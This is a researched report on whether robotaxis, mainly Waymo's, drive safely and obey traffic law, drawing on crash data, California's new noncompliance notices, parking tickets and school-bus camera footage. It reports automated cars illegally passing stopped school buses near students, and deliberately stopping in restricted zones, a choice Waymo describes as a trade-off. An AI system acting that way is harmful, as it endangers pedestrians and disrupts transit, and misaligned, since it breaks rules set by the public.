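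The alliance also argued that data without mileage are of little use for meaningful analysis. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, agree, but they want NHTSA to collect the mileage. NHTSA declined. It said that the order is an early-warning system for defects, that it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. It also declined to collect data on near-misses or traffic signal timing, because of the extra work for companies. NHTSA does plan to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen these questions.

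NHTSA's position is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, since a few similar crash narratives can justify an investigation regardless of mileage. But it means outsiders can't use federal data to calculate a crash rate for any company that doesn't voluntarily disclose its mileage.

### The IIHS comparison

The most thorough independent comparison comes from IIHS. Teoh and colleagues collected all 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors and Cruise each had to report every Cruise crash, and a contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers filed its own copies of Waymo's reports. Merging the duplicates left 977 incidents.

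The researchers then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving manually, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They removed two more because their narratives were too incomplete to use. That left 736 crashes from several companies.

The researchers then had to make these crashes comparable with police records of human drivers' crashes. They read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known company's name on it. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each classification, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 80 crashes police-reportable and 79 possibly police-reportable, and counted all 159.

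The comparison covers only Waymo, because no other company published adequate mileage. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 of the 159 crashes. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

| Area | Waymo driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
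|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall ratio is 0.25 to 0.40, so the reduction is probably between 60 and 75 percent if the method is sound. The Austin result is nearly uninformative because two crashes in half a million miles are compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

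The mix of cities makes little difference to the total, even though Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where the human crash rate is high. At the human crash rate in each city, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

The small gap between Waymo and human drivers in San Francisco is harder to interpret. Waymo's rate was somewhat higher there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, but the gap is small mainly because the recorded human rate was so low. Human drivers in the San Francisco area had about as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix (1.27 per million miles against 1.33), but only half as many police-reported crashes overall. They may have fewer minor crashes, but it seems more likely that a smaller share of their minor crashes is recorded by police, especially as Arizona's reporting threshold was $300 and California's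 was $1,000. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81 percent lower in Phoenix, although these figures are based on only five and seven Waymo crashes.

The gap between Waymo and human drivers varied widely by crash type. Waymo's cars rear-ended the other vehicle in only two of the two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91 percent below the human one. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40 percent lower than for human-driven cars, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's rate of side-impact and angled crashes, which typically happen at intersections, was 61 percent lower.

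### How much depends on judgment

Teoh and colleagues say that perhaps the study's main limitation is that their coding was subjective. Readers can use their tables to check how much the result depends on the coding. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the final sample, and the researchers excluded 308 of them as too minor.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
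|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly police-reportable (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Every crash in the final sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is not a fair comparison, because it compares every Waymo collision, however minor, with only the human crashes that police recorded. But it shows that the result depends on the screening. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 crashes, or 45 percent. Honest disagreement over how to read the crash narratives is unlikely to produce an error that large.

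Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgments against signs in the reports that police had been involved. They found such signs in 16 percent of the crashes they had called too minor, 42 percent of the possible ones and 68 percent of the clear ones. The steady increase suggests that their judgments were sensible. They also take it as a hint that they had overestimated how many crashes would reach the police, which would make their result conservative. This is doubtful, because across all 736 crashes those percentages come to about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless cars, Waymo's rate would be roughly 60 percent below the human one, which is still a large reduction but smaller than their 68 percent.

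Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to hurt. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81 percent lower than the human rate, but 31 of its 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo car. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo car was occupied. Researchers at Waymo have replied that having fewer people at risk benefits the public. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, but note that robotaxis could cancel the benefit by adding traffic.

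The areas compared also didn't match exactly. Waymo drove mainly within San Francisco itself, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding places. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by type of road, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the roads rather than the driving.

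The findings apply only to Waymo's cars on surface streets up to the end of 2024. Waymo didn't carry passengers on freeways until later, so the study can't be used to assess its driving in the freeway construction zones that led California to restrict Waymo in November 2026.

### Waymo's own studies and the insurance claims

Waymo's researchers have reached similar conclusions in several comparisons that use different methods. Their 2024 study, covering 7.1 million miles, found a police-reported crash rate 55 percent below the human rate. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and compares three outcomes that are easier to match between robotaxis and humans than minor crashes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. All three were significantly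 less frequent for Waymo. Collisions between vehicles at intersections contributed most to the reductions. In these collisions, Waymo's rate was 96 percent lower for injury crashes (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent lower for airbag crashes (76 to 98 percent).

Waymo's more recent claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes relies on the much larger mileage the company has since driven. The claim requires that mileage because serious crashes are rare. Teoh and colleagues found only two Waymo crashes with serious injuries in 50 million driverless miles.

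Waymo employees wrote these studies, but IIHS has no stake in Waymo and reached similar results using crash reports that anyone can download. That agreement is reassuring about the analysis, but it is not fully independent evidence, because the two studies cover mostly the same miles and crashes, and IIHS took its mileage from Waymo's paper. If Waymo had overstated its miles, both crash rates would be too low. California's new mileage filings should let the DMV check the figures for that state.

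Critics can also question the human benchmark. Some of Waymo's comparisons add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues call this reasonable, but note that it assumes the unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones that robotaxi companies must report. Their method avoids that assumption but relies on judgments about narratives. The two approaches have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is encouraging.

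The human average also includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A robotaxi could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a robotaxi service safe. They defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive. That makes it the right comparison for estimating how many crashes robotaxis would prevent if they replaced typical drivers, but it is less suitable for setting the standard a company should meet.

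Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. A liability claim arises when someone seeks money from the party they hold responsible. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compares Waymo's claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88 percent fewer than the 78 or so expected from human drivers over the same distance, and two bodily injury claims, 92 percent fewer than the 26 or so expected. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to human drivers of newer cars, which have more safety equipment.

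Both claim counts are small, so the estimated reductions are imprecise. If the expected human figures are exact, nine claims imply a reduction of 78 to 95 percent, and two claims imply a reduction of 72 to 99 percent. Claims can also arrive or change long after a crash, and outsiders cannot download them as they can the federal reports. But claims indicate fault better than crash counts do, because people normally claim against a driver they think was to blame. The claims therefore support the view that Waymo's cars seldom cause costly crashes, but they do not show which rules the cars obey.

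### What happens when a company discloses less

Tesla's driverless service began in Austin in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied. Companies commonly redact some details from crash narratives, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, but Tesla had the full narratives of its early robotaxi crashes in Austin withheld as confidential.

Most of the IIHS method cannot be applied to a crash report without a narrative, because the researchers used narratives to decide what type of crash had occurred, whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor, and whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The remaining fields give the car's speed, its movement before the crash and the worst injury. From these, an outsider can learn that a stationary Tesla was in a crash, but not whether it was waiting at a red light or had stopped abruptly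 in a traffic lane.

Tesla also has not made clear how many of its 10 million miles were driverless. Suppose a company reports ten driverless crashes and 10 million miles. If all the miles were driverless, the rate is one crash per million miles. If a supervisor was in the car for 8 million of them, the rate is five per million, which is above the human average in the IIHS study. A rate this uncertain cannot show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

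Secrecy can also make more open companies look worse, because critics can read a detailed account of each of their mistakes but see only a row of numbers for companies that withhold narratives. Counting newsworthy crashes would therefore penalize disclosure. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA prohibit the redaction of whole narratives and require companies to report mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles separated. With both changes, researchers could apply the same tests to Tesla as to Waymo.

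### What a "main contributor" is

Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was definitely or possibly the primary contributor in 23 of the 159 crashes serious enough to count, or 14 percent. For Waymo's driverless cars, the figure was 10 of 64, and half of those were rated only "maybe." The researchers recorded whose behavior mainly led to each crash, as far as they could tell from the company's own account. They did not record whether the robotaxi broke the law.

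A car can be the main contributor to a crash without breaking a rule. If a robotaxi mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a solid object and brakes hard, and the car behind runs into it, researchers might well call the robotaxi the main contributor, while a police officer might cite the other driver for following too closely. The data seem to include cases of this general kind. Among the 53 front-to-rear crashes serious enough to be included, the automated vehicle was a definite or possible main contributor in seven, although it was the striking vehicle in only three.

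The opposite can also happen. If a robotaxi stops illegally in a bus lane and a distracted driver hits it from behind, the driver is probably the main contributor, but the robotaxi has still committed a violation. The automated vehicle was stopped in 429 of the 736 crashes in the IIHS sample. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots in 970 California autonomous vehicle crash reports*, which covers October 2014 to March 2026, Alam, Zhang and colleagues found that 266 of the 970 were rear-end crashes involving a stopped automated vehicle. Most of these stops were presumably lawful, for traffic or a red light, but the counts don't separate them from illegal stops.

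None of these studies classified crashes by whether the automated vehicle had broken a traffic rule. Teoh and colleagues coded crash type, contribution and seriousness. Alam and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to turn the forms and narratives into a dataset of crash scenarios. A similar system could check each report against a list of traffic rules. This would help as the number of reports grows, since Teoh and colleagues already consider it unsustainable to read them all by hand.

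But the reports often lack the facts that such a checklist would need. To decide whether a car ran a red light, a researcher has to know what color the signal was when the car crossed the stop line, and NHTSA has declined to require detailed signal data. The company may mention the signal in its narrative, but it chooses the wording and can ask to withhold the narrative. California's DMV is better placed because it can demand the video. A violation study based on public narratives alone would probably find some clear cases and leave many undecided, especially for the companies that redact most.

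### Few crashes, repeated violations

Crash data provide good evidence about a few rules. A driver who habitually follows too closely will eventually hit the vehicle ahead. Waymo's cars do this at a very low rate, at most 37 percent of the human rate at the upper end of the confidence interval, which strongly suggests that they keep a safer distance. Their low rate of side-impact and angled crashes is weaker evidence that they obey signals and right-of-way rules, because other drivers' mistakes cause many of those crashes. A defensive robotaxi can avoid some of them by anticipating that another car is about to run a light.

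Most violations don't lead to a crash, so robotaxis can have a low crash rate and still frequently violate most other rules. Their quick reactions make crash rates an even weaker measure of compliance, because a robotaxi can avoid a collision while illegally passing a school bus. Other people also prevent crashes, as when a pedestrian waits for a robotaxi that should have yielded.

Rare driving situations also have little effect on an overall crash rate. By chance alone, an equally safe fleet could easily have had 50 or 80 crashes instead of Waymo's 64. A flaw in how the software handles one kind of temporary sign might cause two or three extra crashes in 50 million miles, too few to detect in the total. The same flaw could produce hundreds of violations if the cars often encountered that sign.

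California's *AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, would have required manufacturers to report every collision and any traffic violation involving their vehicles. The rules the state adopted in 2026 instead rely on police officers to see and record violations.

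## Police notices and parking tickets

Until July 2026, California police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation such as running a red light. The problem became widely known in September 2025, when a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno. The officers stopped the car but found no driver to ticket. The department wrote on social media that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to Newsday (2025). The officers reported the "glitch" to Waymo.

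A California ticket for a moving violation has to go to a licensed person and counts against that person's license, as a DMV spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times's *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A parking ticket applies to the vehicle, so cities could always leave one on a robotaxi. An NBC Bay Area investigation had described this gap in ticketing before 2025, while Cruise was under scrutiny for its pedestrian crash, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Driverless cars immune from traffic tickets in California under current laws*. Because of this gap, San Francisco has records of thousands of parking tickets for Waymo cars, but California has no comparable record of their illegal turns and red-light violations from those years.

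Some other states settled in advance who counts as the driver. The Texas Transportation Code treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, even if nobody is inside, so an Austin officer who saw the same U-turn could ticket the company. Arizona law also lets police cite the company. Georgia defines the operator of a driverless car as whoever causes it to move with the system engaged. That most naturally means the company, though a lawyer could try to argue that it means the passenger who ordered the ride.

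### How a notice reaches the DMV

California instead created a separate procedure, the notice of AV noncompliance, in Assembly Bill 1777, which passed in 2024. The DMV set the details in rules it adopted in April 2026. Any peace officer who sees an alleged violation may issue a notice. The officer records the alleged violation, license plate, date, time and place, and confirms that the autonomous technology was engaged, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

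The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out how a police notice reaches the DMV. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to someone the company sends to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends it to the company's address. The company must submit the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the driving seemed to put other people at risk of injury, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. A company that misses either deadline can lose its driverless permit or have it restricted.

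The California DMV originally wanted the deadline for forwarding a notice to run from when the officer issued it. Companies objected that a mailed notice might take days to arrive, and the DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its choices in writing the rules. The DMV also accepted that a company that never receives a notice has not broken the rule by failing to forward it. Companies must still keep their address current and make sure officers can reach the place where the car's papers are kept.

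Police do not have to send the DMV a copy of a notice. The California State Assembly paper adds that it is unclear how an officer could find out whether the company had forwarded one. If a notice got lost in the mail, the DMV might never learn of it. A company seems unlikely to hide a notice deliberately, because it would be risking its permit to conceal one traffic violation. But without copies from the police, the DMV has no second list to check the company's submissions against.

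The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA, 2025) also saw weaknesses in the draft rules. In comments written with the city's police and fire departments, it argued that a notice should be as easy to issue as an ordinary ticket. The draft form relied on a written account of the violation but left little room for one, and the city wanted more checkboxes. It also asked how an officer who stopped a car with a person in the driver's seat could tell whether the person or the software had been driving when the violation occurred.

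The DMV simplified some of the form's wording. It also decided to require officers to give both the road and the GPS coordinates, which makes the record more precise but the form slower to fill in. An officer who has to spend ten minutes on a form that leads to no fine will probably let some minor violations go.

The city also wanted companies to send the DMV a monthly list of their citations from red-light, speed and transit-lane cameras. The notice procedure covers only violations that a peace officer reports. The camera citations would have allowed a fairer comparison with human drivers.

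The number of notices will depend heavily on where the police are. San Bruno has about 50 officers for 40,000 residents, and officers there caught the U-turn because the car made it in front of them. A human driver who notices a patrol car usually becomes more careful, but a robotaxi probably drives much as it would if the police weren't there. Officers may see a larger share of robotaxis' violations than of human drivers', even if they don't watch robotaxis more closely. That would make robotaxis look worse in a comparison based on police records.

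### What happens after a notice

A notice carries no fine. The DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the department reviews the incident, investigates if necessary, and decides what the company has to fix. It can ask the company for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering commands. If the company cannot correct the problem or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the DMV calls these "incremental enforcement actions".

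Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it hard to respond to a moderate problem. When Cruise's cars kept blocking traffic in August 2023, the department negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. It can now order a similar cut, limit where, when and in what weather the cars drive, or require a person on board. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV used these powers to restrict Waymo's permit, barring the company from freeways (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

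On paper, the permit gives the state much more leverage than a fine. A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a company owned by Alphabet, while losing part of its service area could cost it millions. The company is also the only party that can correct the software in every car. Critics wanted ordinary fines, and the Teamsters union argued that the bill moved California "backwards", according to Wheelfront, a car-news site.

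The weakness of the notices is that nobody knows when the DMV will act on them, whereas a human driver can look up how many points lead to a suspended license. The California State Assembly paper points out that the notices have no specified penalties and that it is unclear what action the DMV may take after one. A threshold based on notices per million miles would be fairer to large fleets than a fixed number of notices, and the DMV now collects the mileage needed to set one.

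### Who can see the notices

Police have been able to issue notices for five months, but no count appears to be public, and the DMV does not appear to publish the notices themselves. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many notices officers have issued or whether one kind of violation accounts for most of them.

Waymo opposed disclosure while the DMV was writing the rules. It warned that publishing details of the notices "could cause significant harm, including misuse by foreign entities", according to Wheelfront. The DMV replied that it would balance transparency against the protection of "sensitive business information". In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV promises to protect trade secrets and anything exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act in the data companies submit.

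Most of a notice seems unlikely to be a trade secret. It records a license plate, a time, a place and an alleged violation, all of which a bystander could have written down. The video and steering data that the DMV can request afterward are more sensitive because they could reveal how the software works. The DMV could publish the notices and withhold those data.

Waymo's record on disclosure is mixed. SFMTA praised Waymo's online safety portal, which gives crash dates and locations that NHTSA withholds from its public files. But in 2022 Waymo sued the DMV to keep other safety information secret, arguing that disclosure would have "a chilling effect across the industry", according to GovTech.

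### Why California dropped disengagement reports

The notices are part of a broader change in what the DMV collects. The April 2026 rules ended the yearly disengagement reports, which counted how often safety drivers took over during testing. The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of how safely a system performs.

Test drivers often take over for routine reasons, so a disengagement doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong. Suppose two companies have identical software, but one tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and the other tells them to wait. The first company would report far more disengagements. The California DMV had warned that disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies.

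Companies now report a takeover during testing only if the driver was responding to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The industry had argued for this measure. It removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove useful evidence about compliance. If a test driver brakes because the car is about to roll through a stop sign, the software may be working as its engineers built it, so the company could reasonably conclude that there was no malfunction and not report the takeover.

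The notice is the most relevant of the new measures for assessing rule compliance, despite its gaps. It is the only one that starts with an alleged violation, and the only one in which someone outside the company decides when there is something to report. The other new measures, such as reports of stuck cars and hard braking, concern reliability and crash risk more than obedience to traffic law.

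### San Francisco's parking tickets

Parking tickets are the largest public record of citations against robotaxis. San Francisco gave Waymo cars 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 between January 1 and July 19, 2026, according to *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (Gazetteer SF, 2026). Gazetteer SF obtained the recent figures from SFMTA. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket.

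The 8,309 tickets since January 2025 cover 565 days, an average of 103 a week. Gazetteer SF's figure of more than 106 is slightly too high; dividing by 78 weeks, or a year and a half, gives 106. More importantly, the number of tickets per week rose steeply over the period, which the average doesn't show.

| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week | Annual rate | Approximate fleet | Tickets per car per year |
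|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 | 589 | 300 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | 4,178 | 800 | 5.2 |
| January 1 to July 19, 2026 | 4,131 | 145 | 7,539 | 1,200 | 6.3 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the fleet grew by a factor of 2.7 and the number of tickets by a factor of seven, so tickets per car more than doubled. Fleet growth therefore explains only part of the increase in tickets, although Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) says they "tracked the fleet's rapid growth".

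The fleet figures are rough. The first covers San Francisco and the other two cover the whole Bay Area, where some of the cars may rarely enter the city. The figure of 1,200 also dates from the end of summer 2026, so it probably overstates the average fleet in the first half of the year. If the average was 1,000 cars, each got tickets at a rate of 7.5 a year. These errors could change the size of the increase since 2025, but they are unlikely to explain the jump from 2024 to 2025.

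The jump may have causes other than worse parking. Each car may have carried more passengers a day and so made more stops. Waymo may have picked up more people in crowded parts of the city, or parking officers may have become quicker to ticket its cars.

Rides are a better measure of exposure than cars, because most rides involve two stops at the curb. Waymo doesn't appear to publish its San Francisco rides separately. It gave 500,000 paid rides a week nationally in March 2026, and about 30 percent of its cars were in the San Francisco area that September. If the area's share of rides was similar, Waymo gave about 150,000 rides a week there. Its 145 tickets a week would then be roughly one per 1,000 rides, or one per 2,000 stops.

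The share of stops that were illegal must be higher than the share ticketed, since parking officers see only a small fraction of stops. If officers ticketed one illegal stop in ten, about 0.5 percent of all stops were illegal, and if they ticketed one in a hundred, about 5 percent were. The lower ticketing rate seems more plausible because a pick-up may last only a minute or two, but no published data establish the actual rate.

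### A human baseline

San Francisco issued 1.2 million parking tickets in 2024, according to heise online's *Waymo*, and has nearly 500,000 registered vehicles, according to Herger's *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (2026). This works out to about 2.4 tickets per registered vehicle, slightly more than the 2.0 per car that Waymo received that year. At the 2026 rate, Waymo's cars were getting more than twice as many tickets as the average vehicle did in 2024.

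This comparison is weak evidence of whether robotaxis or private cars park more lawfully. Many of the city's tickets go to visitors' cars, which are registered elsewhere, so the true average for a local car is lower than 2.4. Private cars and robotaxis also encounter parking rules differently, because a private car is parked most of the time and can get a ticket for an expired meter, while a robotaxi spends much of the day driving and makes dozens of short stops.

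Taxis, ride-hailing cars and delivery vans would make a much better comparison, especially if someone could count tickets per stop. The city could produce part of this baseline by counting the tickets on its taxis' license plates. The published coverage of Waymo's tickets doesn't include such a figure.

Even that comparison would probably be unfair to robotaxis. A taxi driver waiting in a bus zone can drive off when a parking officer appears, and the officer can tell the driver to move along. A robotaxi has no driver to ask, as The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* points out, so an officer who wants to act will probably write a ticket. If robotaxis and taxis made illegal stops equally often, the robotaxis would likely get more tickets.

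### Errors and choices

*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that 2,038 of San Francisco's tickets since January 2025, about a quarter, were for stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Other common violations were stopping in prohibited spaces, obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes. Three locations accounted for 15 percent of the total. Officers wrote 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street, near the tourist attractions of Pier 39, and 369 two blocks away at 150 Beach Street, according to Herger. They wrote 288 on Drumm Street, in the Financial District.

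A parking ticket is strong evidence of an individual violation because the rule is usually painted on the curb or printed on a sign, and the officer has time to check the car. The company can map most restricted curbs, so perception errors are not a very convincing explanation for a car that stops in the same tour-bus zone day after day.

Waymo has offered a different explanation. According to The Washington Times (2025), the company says its cars incur most of their parking violations after dropping off a rider. A car will typically pull into a restricted zone if the only alternatives are a busy road or a spot far from the passenger's destination. If so, many of the tickets come from a deliberate trade-off, in which the car breaks a parking rule to avoid stopping in traffic or making the passenger walk far.

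Human taxi drivers make the same trade-off all the time, and it is sometimes sensible. Letting a passenger out in an empty loading zone is safer than in a traffic lane. Herger, who writes enthusiastically about driverless cars, argues that San Francisco has so few legal places to stop that Waymo can hardly avoid tickets. He thinks the city should give less curb space to private cars and more to shared vehicles.

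Scarce curb space explains some of the tickets, but it is a weaker explanation for those at 85 North Point Street, where officers wrote about one a day for a year and a half. Waymo could have moved its pick-up and drop-off point to a legal spot a few minutes' walk away. Illegal stops can also cause harm. In 2024, Waymo cars that parked illegally or collided with transit vehicles delayed the city's transit service by more than two hours, according to SFMTA data cited by The Washington Times.

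Drop-offs also don't explain every type of ticket. In 2024, 138 of the 589 tickets were for ignoring street-cleaning restrictions, according to Carscoops. Street cleaning follows a posted schedule, and a car ticketed for this was probably waiting at the curb for its next ride. Waymo's cars carried passengers for only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles they drove in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. An empty car has no passenger to inconvenience, so it should be able to find somewhere legal to wait.

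Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it pays its tickets through an SFMTA program for fleets and is working to improve how its cars park, as Maxwell reports. In November 2026, people in San Francisco saw a Waymo car driving with a ticket on its windshield. The fines alone give the company little reason to hurry. At $115 each, 145 tickets a week cost about $16,700, or 11 cents for each of the estimated 150,000 rides. Waymo may have other reasons to care, such as keeping the city's goodwill.

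### What tickets from other cities add

The pattern is even more concentrated in Austin, where 64 of Waymo's 83 parking citations involved tow-away zones. The 83 citations carried $9,325 in fines. Both figures come from city records that the Wall Street Journal obtained and The Next Web summarized. The Next Web concludes that the software has a bug that makes every car misjudge where it may stop.

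That is possible, but the numbers alone aren't enough to establish it. Austin's officers may patrol tow-away zones more closely than other curbs, since a car left in one is more likely to block traffic. Waymo's software may also be making the same trade-off in Austin that the company described in San Francisco. To distinguish a bug from a trade-off, an investigator would need to know whether the car's map marked the zone as restricted, which Waymo can check but the tickets don't record. If the map did mark it, the software had the restriction in its data and the car stopped there anyway.

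Comparing totals between cities is even less informative. Waymo got 75 parking fines in Los Angeles in 2024, about an eighth as many as in San Francisco, according to Carscoops. The two cities differ in how many rides Waymo gave, how crowded the curbs are and how actively officers patrol them, and any of these could explain the gap.

Tickets are better suited to tracking one location over time. If Waymo removed 85 North Point Street from its list of stopping places, tickets there should fall from about seven a week to almost none within days. Tickets to other drivers on the same street would show whether enforcement had changed. The published figures combine 18 months into one total for each address, so they cannot show whether Waymo has already removed the address. SFMTA could answer the question by publishing monthly counts for each address.

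## School-bus cameras and crosswalk counts

Footage from school-bus stop-arm cameras comes closest of any public record to testing whether robotaxis obey a particular rule. Parking tickets and police notices depend on an officer being nearby, but a stop-arm camera travels with the bus, so it is there every time the rule applies, and it films both human drivers and robotaxis. Almost all of the robotaxi footage is of Waymo in Austin, where the school district's cameras recorded its cars illegally passing stopped buses at least 26 times in the 2025–26 school year.

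### How footage becomes a citation

In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus, unless the bus is on the other side of a divided highway (Community Impact, 2025). The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

When the camera software detects a possible violation, it sends the footage to BusPatrol, the contractor that runs the system. BusPatrol's staff discard the clips that don't seem to show an offense. The district's police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes. The fine is $300. Because the citation goes to the owner, police can issue one to Waymo even though its car has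 no driver.

A robotaxi that illegally passes a bus should therefore be about as likely to get a citation as a human driver who does the same. Fines pay for the camera program, which could encourage reviewers to flag doubtful cases, but that would affect every kind of vehicle. The footage still doesn't provide a count of the vehicles that stopped and waited.

### From Atlanta to Austin

The case began with a bystander's phone video of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car came out of a side street beside the bus, paused, and then steered around the front of it. The car passed close to students who were getting off and continued along the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos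 show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. That might explain why the car first moved, but it does not explain well why the car continued past the stop arm.

NHTSA had only this incident on record when it opened investigation PE25013 on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

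The Atlanta case prompted Austin ISD to review its own bus-camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, said that no bus driver had reported a Waymo car. The cameras had recorded 12 violations by October 29, so a record based on drivers' complaints would have missed all of them. The drivers may have been used to illegal passing, since the district mailed more than 6,700 citations to all kinds of vehicles between August and late November.

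| Date | Violations recorded in Austin | Running total | State of Waymo's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 4, 2025 | 14 | 14 | Before the correction |
| November 5 to 14 | 5, including one on November 14 with a student still in the road | 19 | Correction reaching the cars in stages |
| December 1 | 1; the bus's lights had been flashing for nearly a minute | 20 | Correction on every car since November 17 |
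| December 11, 13 and 19 | 3 | 23 | Same, or possibly a later update |
| January 12, 2026 | 1, after a remote agent's wrong answer | 24 | Same |
| January 14 | 1, past a bus on a special-needs route | 25 | Same |
| March 25 | 1 | At least 26 | Same |

The later dates come from FOX 7 Austin, the NTSB and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The detail about the flashing lights comes from Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. One of the later dates, December 13, 2025, looks odd because it was a Saturday, so either the bus was on a weekend trip or someone recorded the wrong date.

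On November 20, the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported an average of 1.5 violations a week. Waymo refused. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had paused, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The federal investigation had started with one video, and the district's footage provided 19 documented cases.

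### What the November update corrected

Waymo explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software has features to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and moved it on while the stop arm was still out.

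Waymo's engineers found this in October. The company decided on October 30 to correct it outside the normal release schedule and installed the new software between November 5 and November 17. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10.

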